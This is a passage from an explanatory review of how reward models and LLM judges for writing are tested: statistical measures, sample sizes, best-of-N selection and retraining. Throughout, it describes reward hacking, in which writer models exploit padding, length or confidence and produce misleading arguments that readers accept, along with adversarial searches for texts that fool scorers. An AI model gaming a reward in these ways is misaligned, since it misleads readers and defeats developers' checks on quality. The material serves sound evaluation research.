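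The dispute is about how the writer model came to produce misleading arguments. It doesn't affect the finding that readers who had the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. Even before the training, their error rate was 40.8%, when guessing would give 50%. Testers who rely on a quick blind comparison can therefore conclude that a text is better when it is only more convincing.

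Where facts matter, testers can use an answer key or readers with no time limit. In the story experiment, groups of three to five such readers supplied the correct answers. For fiction, testers can give some of the pairs to readers with no time limit. If these readers often disagree with those who judged quickly, the quick verdicts are not a reliable standard for the remaining pairs.

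## Which comparisons and how much data does a verdict need?

Once readers have confirmed that the test texts really are better or worse, the tester must turn the scores into a verdict. Different summaries of the same scores can lead to opposite verdicts, and a small or repetitive set of texts may not support any verdict.

### Four measures that can disagree

The studies so far mostly report one of these measures:

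- Pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the better text scores higher ÷ all pairs
- Mean paired change = average of (score after the change − score before it)
- Standardized mean difference = (mean score after − mean score before) ÷ √((SD after² + SD before²) / 2)
- Attack success rate = adversarial texts that meet the study's criterion ÷ all adversarial texts tried

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Dividing by it lets a tester compare scorers that use different scales.

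The following invented test has five tasks, each with a better and a worse answer, and a tester pads the worse answer with filler. Scorers A and B give the same scores until the tester adds the filler.

| Task | Better answer | Worse answer | Worse answer padded, scorer A | Worse answer padded, scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
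| 5 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 |

The measures disagree about which scorer resists padding better:

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired change | +1.0 | 0 | B |
| Standardized mean difference | +0.58 | 0 | B |
| Pairwise accuracy after padding | 100% | 80% | A |
| Attack success rate, if the padded answer must overtake the better one | 0% | 20% | A |
| Attack success rate, if the score must only rise | 100% | 20% | B |

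Scorer B's average change is zero because four small falls cancel one large rise. B is the riskier scorer for best-of-N selection, since it would pick the padded answer on task 5, while A still picks the better answer every time. A may do more harm in reinforcement learning, because padding raises its score on every task and the writer model could learn to pad in general. Testers should choose a measure that suits how the scorer will be used, and publish the individual changes too. An attack success rate also depends on the search budget, and an average over edits depends on the mix of edits.

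Papers calculate "effect size" in different ways, and the results are not comparable. Xu and colleagues use the standardized mean difference above. Zang and colleagues instead divide the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes. For scorer A, this gives 2.83 rather than 0.58, because padding raises all five scores by similar amounts.

### What to compare a result with

The most accurate trained reward model in *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of creative writing, agreed with human preferences 78% of the time. That could be close to the best any scorer can do, because people also disagree with each other. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 76.8% to 84.8% of the time on which of two stories was better. The two studies used different stories, so these figures don't show that the reward model judges as well as a person. Testing that requires independent readers'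 verdicts on the same pairs the model judged.

A scorer can agree with a human reader more often than two readers agree with each other. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every reader finds it with probability r, independently of the others. Two readers then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². If they agree 76.8% of the time, r is about 0.87, so a perfect scorer would match a single reader on about 87% of pairs. *TripScore* (2025) uses the same reasoning for judgments of travel plans, with three possible verdicts instead of two. The assumption of a single right answer is more doubtful for stories, where readers may have different tastes.

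Human ratings can show a difference between two conditions even when raters barely agree on single texts. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), agreement among three raters on individual texts was 0.04 for originality and 0.23 for craft, where 0 is chance. But averaged over 50 matched pairs, their craft ratings were 0.46 points higher when the writer model got all its instructions at once, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.67. Of the 50 pairs, 34 favoured that condition, 10 favoured the other and 6 were tied, so the higher average was not due to a few extreme pairs.

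Comparing unedited copies of a text shows how much a result can vary when nothing has changed. A reward model normally gives identical texts identical scores, but an LLM judge may prefer one of two exact copies. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) found no false preferences in 102 pairs of copies, for either of two judges under either of two prompts. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would still get through 102 pairs without an error 5% of the time. In an earlier experiment, another judge called all 40 pairs of ordinary copies ties but chose a winner in all 80 pairs of blank texts. Pooling these results would have given it a false preference rate of 67%, although it made no mistakes on real text.

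Scores for unrelated text provide a low baseline. Xu and colleagues replaced each text with one written for a different task, such as a review of another paper. Scores from one LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not fall significantly on two of the three sets of peer reviews. If a judge doesn't reliably give lower scores to reviews of the wrong paper, its scores for subtler changes are hard to interpret.

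A good reference answer shows whether a change in score is large. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed text to compare it with. In the invented test, the better answer always scores 3 points above the worse one. Padding raises scorer A's scores by 1 point on average, which closes a third of that gap.

### How precise is 48 out of 60?

Suppose a scorer prefers the intact text to a damaged copy in 48 of 60 pairs, or 80%. Another 60 pairs would probably give a slightly different figure, so the tester should report a range. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions. With p for the observed share, n for the number of pairs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

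(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.8 and n = 60, this is (0.832 ± 0.106) / 1.064, or about 68% to 88%. The result is clearly better than chance, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a fairly weak scorer from a good one. Halving its width takes about four times as many pairs.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small tests. If a scorer gets all 60 pairs right, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 94% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

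### Sixty pairs from ten prompts

The calculation assumes 60 independent pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini used 60 pairs in their check with scrambled stories, but took six from each of only ten writing prompts. If a judge has trouble with stories about museums, it may get all six museum pairs wrong, and five of those errors would add little information to the first.

A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, estimates the loss. If ρ is the correlation between results from the same prompt and m is the number of pairs per prompt, the number of pairs has to be divided by 1 + ρ(m − 1):

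| Correlation within a prompt | 60 pairs are worth | Wilson interval for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 independent pairs | 68% to 88% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 49% to 94% |

In the last row, the scorer might be no better than chance. Related questions matter much more in some real tests than in others. Anthropic's Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for them tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

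Resampling whole prompts deals with the problem without an estimate of ρ. A program draws ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all six pairs for each prompt drawn. It then calculates the accuracy and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these accuracies form the interval. If the scorer got every pair right on eight prompts and every pair wrong on the other two, the interval runs from 50% to 100%.

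This method can be overconfident when there are few prompts. If the 12 errors fell almost evenly across the ten prompts, the interval would be only 75% to 83%, far too narrow for such a small test. GYROval cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 groups for a related method. Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge the problem. When they ran one of their own procedures on pure noise, it reported a real difference 6% of the time, when about 2.5% would be expected. Using more prompts with fewer pairs each would usually be a better use of the same effort.

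### Why "no significant increase" is not robustness

Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a scorer passes a manipulation test if its average score does not rise significantly, so a scorer that rewards the manipulation is more likely to pass when the test uses fewer texts. Suppose padding raises a scorer's scores by an average of 0.2 standard deviations of the score changes. This scorer would pass about four times in five with 20 texts, but would almost always fail with 500.

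It can also fail a scorer for a trivial effect. Xu and colleagues tested one scorer that measures how much information a review shares with a reference review. This scorer failed the rephrasing test on one data set because its scores rose by 0.07 standard deviations, which may be too small a change to matter in practice.

It is better to decide how large a change would matter, then check whether the data rule out one that large. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, did this for 29 measures of peer-review quality, all scored by an LLM judge. They compared human reviews with machine rewrites meant to keep the same content, and called a measure robust only if the data showed that its average shift was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. A measure would be "inconclusive" if the test neither detected a shift nor ruled out a large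 one, whereas it would pass under Xu and colleagues' rule. Six measures were robust and the other 23 shifted significantly. One of those 23 had an average shift of 0.051, below the limit of 0.066, but the data were too variable to show that the true shift was also below the limit.

However, they base each limit on how much that measure's changes vary, so an erratic measure is allowed to shift further. Of two measures on a 100-point scale, one could shift by 2.5 points and the other by only 0.6. A limit based on practical consequences, such as the smallest shift that would change which text gets selected, would avoid this.

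Ruling out shifts in both directions also takes more data than ruling out a shift in one. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators, needed substantially more items to show that the judge was equivalent to the annotators than to show that it was not much worse. A manipulation test needs only an upper limit on the shift, because only a rise in score is a fault.

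Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated such a limit for how much training increases an LLM judge's preference for predictable stories. Each judge compared 200 pairs of stories. When asked which story was better, training raised no judge's estimated preference for the predictable one by as much as one percentage point. But the stories came from only ten prompts, so the estimates could easily have missed a real change. To account for this, Nik Khah and Bahreini resampled the prompts 5,000 times, recalculated the increase each time, and took the value that 95% of the results fell below as the limit.

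The largest of these upper bounds was 2.7 points for a pair with an average difference in predictability, and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. It is therefore very unlikely that the preference for predictable stories grew by 10 points, but it could have grown by 2. The untrained version of the same judge already favoured predictable stories by about 2.6 points, so this preference could have doubled undetected. The researchers chose to calculate the bound after seeing the results, and each pair mixed stories from different stages of training, so the bound may partly reflect a preference for one stage's writing.

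### Rare failures that an average hides

Best-of-N selection can find rare overrated texts that a small test misses. If a reward model badly overrates 1% of bad texts, a test with 60 bad texts has a 55% chance of including none of the overrated ones. To show with 95% confidence that the model badly overrates fewer than 1% of texts, a tester needs about 300 independent texts and no such failures.

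Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that about half of the texts chosen by best-of-64 come from the top 1% of scores, which hardly affect an average. The spread of the scores matters as well as their mean. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider right and wrong answers whose scores both follow a bell curve. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

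N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about N = 7 texts. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it happens at about N = 3,000. Two scorers with the same average gap between good and bad texts can therefore be safe at very different levels of selection.

Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice, at least where answers can be checked. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved programming. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their special measure at predicting where limiting N would help. None of the tasks involved judging prose, so the result may not apply to writing quality.

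A more common problem is a summary statistic that pools different tasks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied an LLM judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across 5,000 prompts. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. When the judge was used to pick the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

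An overall pass can also hide a weak category. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, an LLM judge passed overall but chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs that tested whether answers followed precise instructions.

### Fixing the rule and counting the tests

A tester who chooses the pass mark after seeing the scores can make almost any scorer pass. Usami and colleagues decided in advance that a judge would pass only if the lower bound on its success rate was at least 75%. One judge's lower bound was 74.5%, so it failed. A threshold of 74% would have been reasonable if set in advance, but choosing it after seeing that result would have made the test meaningless.

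Nik Khah and Bahreini also fixed their 80% pass mark for scrambled stories in advance, and required the lower end of the Wilson interval to be above 50%. With 60 pairs, the second condition adds nothing, because the 48 correct answers needed to reach 80% already put the lower end at 68%. It would matter in a smaller test, where 8 correct answers out of 10 would fail with a lower end of 49%. The rule should also state the question, which texts to exclude, how to treat ties and any categories that must pass separately.

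Testing many alterations creates false alarms even when the rule is fixed. At the usual 5% threshold, a scorer with no weaknesses has a 76% chance of failing at least one of 28 independent tests. Several corrections exist. Suppose five alterations give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, where a p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme:

| Correction | Thresholds, from the smallest p-value up | Alterations flagged |
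|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 for all | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167 and so on, stopping at the first miss | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, flagging everything up to the last success | 3 |

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged alterations, which suits an exploratory search for weaknesses that the tester will check again on new texts. Any correction has to count every comparison the tester ran, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report.

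These corrections make it harder to call any change significant. If a scorer passes whenever its scores don't increase significantly, the correction makes passing easier, and adding more tests can hide a real weakness. The same correction makes passing harder if the scorer passes only when there is significant evidence that any increase is below a preset limit, as in Amirshahi and colleagues' test.

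## Does passing the tests, or retraining to pass them, lead to better writing?

Developers test reward models to get better writing, so the outcome that matters is readers' opinion of the texts selected using a reward model's scores or written by a model trained on them. Few studies evaluate these texts, and many of those that do use another model in place of readers.

### Light and heavy optimisation

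Stiennon and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2020. They trained writer models against an early version of their reward model, varying the drift penalty to optimise some lightly and others heavily. Labelers compared each model's summaries with reference summaries written by the posts' authors.

The summaries improved with light optimisation against the reward model. With more optimisation, the labelers liked them less than the model predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones people liked less.

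The team also used best-of-N selection to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older measure based on shared words. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a clearly lower quality. ROUGE also agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs written by models that had only learned to imitate reference summaries, but on about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs written by models trained on human feedback.

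The final reward models still had flaws. The larger one undervalued edits that shortened a summary and often preferred a title repeated twice to the title alone. Even so, labelers preferred summaries from the writer model trained on it to the reference summaries about 70% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered the figure to about 65%, so the bias towards length accounted for roughly a quarter of the lead over 50%, and the rest seems to have been real improvement. A reward model can fail some tests and still improve writing, as long as developers don't optimise against it too hard.

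### Professional writers judge the selected edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether their reward model for writing quality could pick out better prose. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. A version of each model that had learned from professional writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of each of its drafts, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below its draft.

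Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text: the first draft, the highest-scoring revision, and one of the remaining revisions, chosen at random. Three of the writers ranked each set.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Revision with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The comparison between the two revisions is the most informative because the same editing model wrote both. Choosing a revision by score rather than at random improved the average rank by 0.51, while replacing the draft with a random revision improved it by only 0.17. The first figure may understate the benefit of selection, since the random revision had also passed the reward model's filter.

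Writers agreed with the scores more often when the gap between two versions was larger. They preferred the higher-scoring version in 66% of all pairs, but in only 55% of pairs that differed by half a point or less on the ten-point scale, and in 80% of pairs that differed by more than 3 points. A developer could therefore treat small differences as ties and choose between those texts in some other way.

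This is direct evidence that a reward model can help select better writing, but under favourable conditions. Choosing from 20 revisions is light optimisation. The editing models and the reward model had also learned from the same collection of edits, so the revisions were probably close to the kind of text that the reward model judges most accurately. The result also does not show whether the reward model recognises good writing or mainly penalises phrases that AI overuses. Removing those phrases can improve an AI draft, so either kind of reward model might have done well here. The difference would matter more if developers used the score to train a writer model, which could learn to avoid those phrases without improving anything else.

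### Readers judge new stories

The reward model in *LitBench* agreed with Reddit users' votes on 78% of pairs of human stories. To test whether it could also judge AI stories, *LitBench* had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 writing prompts. The reward model ranked the stories, and 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair.

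They chose the story the reward model scored higher 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best LLM judge on the benchmark at 73%, did no better than chance on the new stories.

A result of 57% is modest for such an easy comparison. The two stories were the top and bottom of a long list, so the top story's advantage over an average one is probably smaller. However, individual readers' choices are noisy. When Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had general readers compare literary passages, two readers would have chosen the same passage in only about 55% of pairs. If the crowd-workers here agreed equally often, and one text in each pair is better, even a perfect scorer would match a single reader only about 66% of the time. The 57% may therefore be closer to the achievable limit than it looks, though 40 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

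The fall from 78% has at least two possible causes. The benchmark used human stories and the new test used AI stories, and Reddit votes combine many people's opinions whereas each crowd-worker gave one. Accuracy on the benchmark did not reliably predict the size of the benefit or the difference between the two scorers. They were only 5 points apart on the benchmark, but only one was useful for choosing new stories.

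### How well do test scores predict the result of training?

A more systematic approach is to train a writer model on each of several reward models and check whether the reward models with better test scores produce better writers. Lamparth and colleagues review such experiments.

The most thorough known study of this question is by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), not the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading arguments. They trained ten reward models on preference data with increasing amounts of false labels. They then optimised against each model, using the others in turn as the standard of true quality. For each combination, they measured regret, or how far the result fell short of the best possible by that standard. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and success after optimisation, where 1 means identical rankings.

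| Use of the reward model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning with a moderate penalty for drift | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.61 is useful but leaves plenty of room for error. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two reward models on the test would give the better result about 72% of the time, or about 78% at a correlation of 0.75. Making the test more demanding, for example by including more responses to each prompt, raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

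These correlations may overstate how well the test would help a developer choose between good reward models. The researchers created large differences in quality by adding false labels, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. They also used another reward model to judge quality, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test predicts readers' opinions.

A smaller comparison found no such relationship. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) trained the same writer model once with each of four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the writer with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6 produced the writer with the highest. But the four averages lay within 1.2 points of each other, and most of the top writer's advantage was in school mathematics. With only four runs, chance could easily have produced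 this order.

The outcome also depends on the writer model. In RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Malik and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model with a high score can still give poor results in reinforcement learning if it was built on a different base model from the writer. The score can't reflect this because it is the same whichever writer model the developer plans to train.

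These studies measured reward models' accuracy on benchmarks of ordinary preference pairs or of pairs designed to be difficult. They did not measure whether a reward model that detects damage or ignores padding leads to better prose. One way to find out is to retrain a reward model until it does better on tests for damage and padding, then compare the writing produced using it with the writing produced using the original.

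### Three ways to retrain a reward model

The simplest way to retrain a reward model is to add the texts that fooled it to its training data, each labeled as worse than an ordinary text. Suppose a page of gibberish scores 3 points above a normal answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the training penalty for this pair is about 3.05, roughly ten times the 0.31 penalty for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 1 point. Training therefore quickly lowers the score of gibberish.

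Another method is to penalise the reward model whenever a worthless change raises a score. If padding raises a text's score from 2.0 to 2.6, the extra penalty might be 0.6. If the score stays the same or falls, there is no extra penalty. This method requires confidence that the change is worthless, but not a second text for comparison.

Developers can also train a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding a penalty such as the squared difference between the two scores. They have to combine this with ordinary training on preference pairs, or the reward model could give every text the same score. If some paraphrases are clumsy, the reward model learns to overlook clumsiness.

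A fault in the training data can also be removed before training. In the *LitBench* data, the preferred story was longer in 65.25% of pairs. *LitBench* removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this step strongly preferred longer stories, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. However, the test pairs had been balanced in the same way, so any preference for length was bound to lower accuracy on them. Readers did not compare stories chosen by the models trained with and without balancing.

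### Did the retrained reward models produce better writing?

Bukharin and colleagues used the first method with the bad answers that Adv-RM's search had found. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and searched it for faults. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They then used the retrained reward models in reinforcement learning. Training could continue for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before reward hacking appeared, and the resulting writer models performed better. In one part of the study, however, a large reward model again replaced human judges, so a writer model could raise its score without pleasing readers.

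The extra training time is useful in practice because developers don't know in advance where quality will start to fall. But the reward model may still have had faults when the search failed after two rounds, since Adv-RM can't find errors that both of its reward models share.

The method also depends on correct labels. The team didn't ask people to label the new pairs, because the search succeeded often. At the lowest success rate in their human check, 79%, about 210 of 1,000 new pairs would contain an answer that readers didn't consider worse. Some of these would be ties, which do little harm, but others would teach the reward model the wrong preference.

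Wu and colleagues, who introduced reWordBench, trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On conversations with subtle differences, this roughly halved the accuracy lost to their various alterations, including kinds that were not in the training data. They then had language models compare answers obtained with the retrained reward model to answers obtained with a standard one. In the best of several results, answers obtained with the retrained model won 59% of the comparisons, a modest advantage over an even split.

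Pathmanathan and Huang added the overrated and underrated answers that REFORM had found to the reward model's training data. They reported that the reward model became more robust and that writer models trained with it kept their quality. This is a reasonable result for a repair, but it is not evidence of better writing, and their data concerned safety.

The clearest evidence from human raters comes from an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2023), which Lamparth and colleagues also describe. Shen's team retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on "contrast instructions", similar-looking requests that need different answers. Its accuracy on ordinary preference tests changed by at most one point. But when the team trained one writer model with the original reward model and another with the retrained one, human raters found the second writer more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. Chance in the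 ratings is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the team trained each writer only once, and repeating the same training can produce a different result.

In this case, the ordinary accuracy figure didn't reflect an improvement that readers noticed. The result supports using specially made texts for training as well as testing. But contrast instructions mainly test whether an answer fits the request, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would improve style.

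Retraining can also make a scorer look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues' retrained search-engine scorer mostly withstood a short search but not a long one. Reinforcement learning is a long search, so retraining that only makes faults harder to find may delay reward hacking instead of preventing it. Adv-RM's threefold increase in training steps could be such a delay.

### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

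Even a repair that works completely can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when developers remove one shortcut from a reward model, the writer model may exploit another that remains, which they call reward bias substitution. For example, cautious answers are often longer because they include qualifications. If a developer penalises length, the writer model can shorten its answers by dropping the qualifications, and many reward models already give higher scores to confident answers.

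Removing a shortcut can have several results. If the writing improves and other shortcuts don't change, the removal is a success. If the writing improves but another shortcut becomes more common, the gain hides a new problem. If the writing gets no better, or gets worse, while another shortcut becomes more common, the result is substitution. If the writing gets worse and no other shortcut becomes more common, the result is overcorrection, because the "shortcut" had provided useful information.

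Their main theorem is that a fixed set of test texts can't always distinguish these results. This applies to any measure computed from the test texts, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows why. Suppose every text has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model's score is

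length + confidence + quality

and the developer removes length, leaving confidence + quality. In the test set, the three features are unrelated to one another and follow a bell curve. Removing length raises pairwise accuracy from about 70% to 75%, so the correction looks like a success.

The developer then uses the corrected score to train four writer models. The models differ in how length correlates with the other features in their original drafts, and each of these correlations is 0.5, −0.5 or zero. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated with each other. The last two columns compare training on the corrected score with training on the original one.

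| Writer model | In its drafts, longer texts tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worse | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | Worse and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | Better and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | Better | 0 | −0.5 |

The figures follow from one rule. In this setting, with the penalty for drift set to 1, each feature in the score raises its own average by 1 and changes the average of any other feature by the correlation between the two. For writer C, the original score raises quality by 1 directly and by 0.5 through length, for a total of 1.5, while the corrected score raises it by only 1. The original score raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because longer drafts are less confident, while the corrected score raises it by 1.

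The correction therefore succeeds for A, hides a new problem for B, causes substitution for C and overcorrects for D. We can't tell from the test set which of these will happen, because the four cases share the same reward model, correction and test texts and differ only in the writer model.

(In the published proof, longer drafts are *more* confident where the two are related, so removing length makes the writer less confident as well. Most people would welcome that, but the paper's definition counts any change in another shortcut as redirection. Reversing the sign, as in this example, gives the more worrying case and leaves the proof intact.)

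The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the score minus the penalty for drift, and that the penalty is equally strong in all four cases. It also assumes that the test texts differ from the writer models' own drafts. The bell curves and simple sums make the proof easier, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on them.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common or that fixed tests are useless. Xueru Wen and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, which suggests that such tests often give a fair indication of what will happen. But a better test score doesn't prove that a correction worked.

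The correction can also change how strongly the score influences training. Correcting for length narrows the spread of scores in this test set. If all score gaps halved, every ranking would stay the same, but training would proceed as if the penalty for drift had doubled. An apparent benefit of removing a shortcut might therefore come only from gentler optimisation, which Stiennon and colleagues' curve shows can help considerably. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after any correction so that others can check for this.

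### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four writer models at each setting.

They then tested the writer models on multiple-choice questions and open-ended trivia questions. For the trivia, each model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

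| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

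The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But at the highest penalty, the writer models got far more trivia questions wrong while their stated confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Training without the penalty didn't cause the problem, so the penalty must have been responsible. The models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it didn't change significantly.

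The experiment is good evidence that correcting for length can cause harm elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the writer models began using confidence as a new shortcut. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, with 15 of the 19 extra points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not check whether the reward model scored more confident answers higher in this experiment. The penalty may instead have removed something that helped the models answer correctly, which would be closer to overcorrection.

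The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The tests measured factual knowledge, so they don't show whether readers would have found the shorter answers better or worse written.

In another experiment, on best-of-N selection, the same team applied a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. The average absolute correlation between score and length for five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers to a set of general chat questions, so length bias seemed to have almost disappeared.

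But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five models favouring longer answers, the four newer ones more strongly than before. The quality of the selected chat answers, as measured by a language model, fell for two reward models and rose for two others. For one reward model, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points.

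A simpler explanation for this failure than substitution is that the pattern across all questions differed from the pattern within each one, as in Landesberg's study. A tester could have found the problem on a fixed set of texts by comparing several answers to each question. The trivia result was harder to foresee because it appeared only after the writer models had changed.

### Testing on the trained writer model's own outputs

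A fixed test set contains only texts that someone chose before training, but the trained writer model's outputs show which kinds of text the score made more common, including any that no tester thought of. To judge a correction, a developer can train two copies of a writer model, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and give both the same new tasks. Readers who don't know which copy wrote which text then compare the results, and a program or a second group of readers measures how much each copy uses the other shortcuts.

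Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to tell the possible results apart. The proof is short because they define the results by these same measurements: whether true quality rose or fell, and whether any other listed shortcut changed. Making the measurements is harder. The measure of true quality has to come from suitable readers or an answer key, and the list of shortcuts has to be long enough. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. If none of the listed features changes, the developer can rule out substitution only among those features.

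The list could easily be too short. A separate audit of the reward model used in the length-penalty experiment tested 17 features and found 10 that raised the model's scores but that an LLM judge rated unfavorably. They included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The audit did not test confidence. A writer model may not learn to use a feature even if the reward model scores it highly, which is another reason to examine the writer's outputs.

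Such tests are still uncommon. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training and found none with enough evidence to confirm a clean success. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, though in two of these the loss appeared only when Lamparth's team repeated the evaluation. Another 12 measured the resulting texts and reported an improvement, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other shortcuts. The remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimisation.

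Full reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so the researchers suggest checking with a short training run or best-of-N selection instead. They also recommend using at least two writer models built on different base models, since the same correction can help one and harm another. If quality falls, the developer can try removing only part of the shortcut's effect. If that improves the writing, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the feature treated as a shortcut was probably useful.

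If the writer model has already been trained, testers can also build new tests from its outputs. They can cut suspected padding from its highest-scoring texts, restore qualifications it has dropped, or damage the texts in small ways, and then compare the reward model's scores with readers' judgments. A reward model that scored such changes accurately in ordinary drafts may score them badly in these texts. Stiennon and colleagues' curve is a reason to repeat the comparison at several strengths of optimisation, because a writer model that improves after light training can get worse if the training continues.
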